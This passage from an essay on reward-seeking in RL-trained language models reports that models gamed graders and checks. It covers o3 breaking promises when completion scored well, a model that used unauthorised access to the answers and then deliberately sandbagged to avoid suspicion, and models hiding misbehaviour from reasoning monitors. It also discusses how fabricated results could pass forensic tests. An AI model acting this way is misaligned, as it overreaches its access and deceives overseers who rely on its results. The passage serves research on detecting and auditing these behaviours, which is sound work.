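Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then had to keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task:

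| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken the promise at a similarly high rate before it read any documents, so the big change was that it became honest once it believed honesty scored well. Its honesty would presumably last only as long as that belief. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, even on trivial matters such as quotation marks, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others.

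Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. A model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a single case, but it amounts to adjusting a result to pass a plausibility test.

More varied training may strengthen the tendency, because pleasing the grader works in every environment, while a trick for one kind of task does not. *Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion with a toy mathematical model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), led by Teun van der Weij with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, variety favours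 strategies that work across environments.

The effect does not appear in every model. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such change. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's. With only one positive result, from a single company's training run, and one failed replication, it is unclear how general the problem is.

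The nearest evidence on invented content in papers concerns references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, and never checked whether the sources existed, scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

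That is what one would expect if training had rewarded looking scholarly. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. The models may just have been following the instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

None of these studies used statcheck, GRIM or any other forensic test as a reward, and it is unclear whether anyone has. We can therefore only predict that such a reward would produce invented results that are internally consistent. The arithmetic behind this prediction is solid, but how fast agents would start producing such results depends on how often they invent results to begin with and how much more reward those results receive.

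### Using the tests under optimization

Developers can keep the tests out of the reward, but they would also have to avoid using them to choose between versions of a model or drafts of a paper, because choosing that way still favors whatever passes. If an agent writes ten drafts, each with a different wrong mean for a group of 28, the chance that at least one passes GRIM is 96%.

Even a strict separation may not be enough, because a model that has learned to please graders in general could adapt to tests it has only read about. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's behaviour just by having it learn from documents about the grader, and descriptions of GRIM and statcheck are public.

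Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when training amplifies an unwanted trait. This could work for traits that a program can recognise reliably. For invented results, the program could rely only on the tests' flags, so it would penalise only the inventions that the tests detect. Brennan and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment that penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models continued to misbehave but hid it.

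Some tests are better held back and run on the agent's papers throughout training, without rewarding or penalising the results. If failures become rare on the rewarded tests but stay common on the held-back ones, the agent has probably learned to pass the rewarded tests without learning better research habits. The held-back tests should come from a different row of the ranking from the rewarded ones. Holding back GRIMMER while rewarding GRIM would reveal little, because numbers computed from any single dataset normally pass both.

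Authors cannot check or contest a secret test, however, and the dispute over statcheck's public reports shows how much trouble this can cause. Journals could publish their methods and keep secret only which ones they will run on a given paper. Anyone whose paper is flagged should still get the full calculation.

Journals can request complete data and logs, which are the hardest things to invent, from a random sample of papers. The sample has to include papers that no test flagged, since those are what an optimized author produces. If a journal audits 5% of papers, a single invented paper will probably escape audit. But one agent can write hundreds, and the chance that 100 invented papers all escape is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. A failed audit would then be a reason to examine everything else the same system wrote.

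Whether audits also discourage invention depends on how much honest work is rewarded. In the table of training rounds, real experiments earn a fifth as much as invented ones. If an invented experiment that fails an audit earns nothing, developers would have to audit 80% of papers to cancel the advantage of inventing. If it also incurred a penalty equal to the reward for nine papers, auditing 8% would be enough. If sound experiments earned the full reward whatever their results, any rate of auditing would favour them, so rewarding null results may do more good than auditing more papers.

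Because agents still keep poor records, a harsh penalty for missing logs would fall mainly on agents that actually ran their experiments. The logging should also happen outside the agent's control, or training will shape the logs too.

Developers can also make honest reporting easier. Miyai and colleagues first told their writing agent in capital letters not to invent data, but it still tended to do so when it lacked enough information about the experiments. Giving it a clear, structured summary of the results, with each setting described in detail, was particularly important. The finished papers still described some minor experiments that the agent had never run, but the improvement took little effort and did not require detecting fabrication.

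There is also a good argument for giving authors the tests openly. Many errors in papers are slips that nobody tried to hide, and inconsistencies fell steeply at the journals that adopted statcheck during peer review. An agent that checks its own tables and returns to the result files after every flag will write more accurate papers. If the agent instead changes digits until the flag disappears, it removes the only visible sign of the error. A program that inserts numbers directly from the result files would prevent this, since the agent could then correct a number only at its source.

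Making the tests public makes their flags less useful for finding fabrication. The retracted papers in Crone's comparison already had fewer inconsistent p-values than the controls, and the gap could widen if careful fabricators keep checking their numbers and hurried honest authors do not. The arithmetic tests are still worth making public, because they are good at finding real mistakes and internally consistent fabricated data passes them anyway. Tests of variation and subject knowledge are worth withholding, because they would become much less useful than the arithmetic tests if authors worked to pass them.
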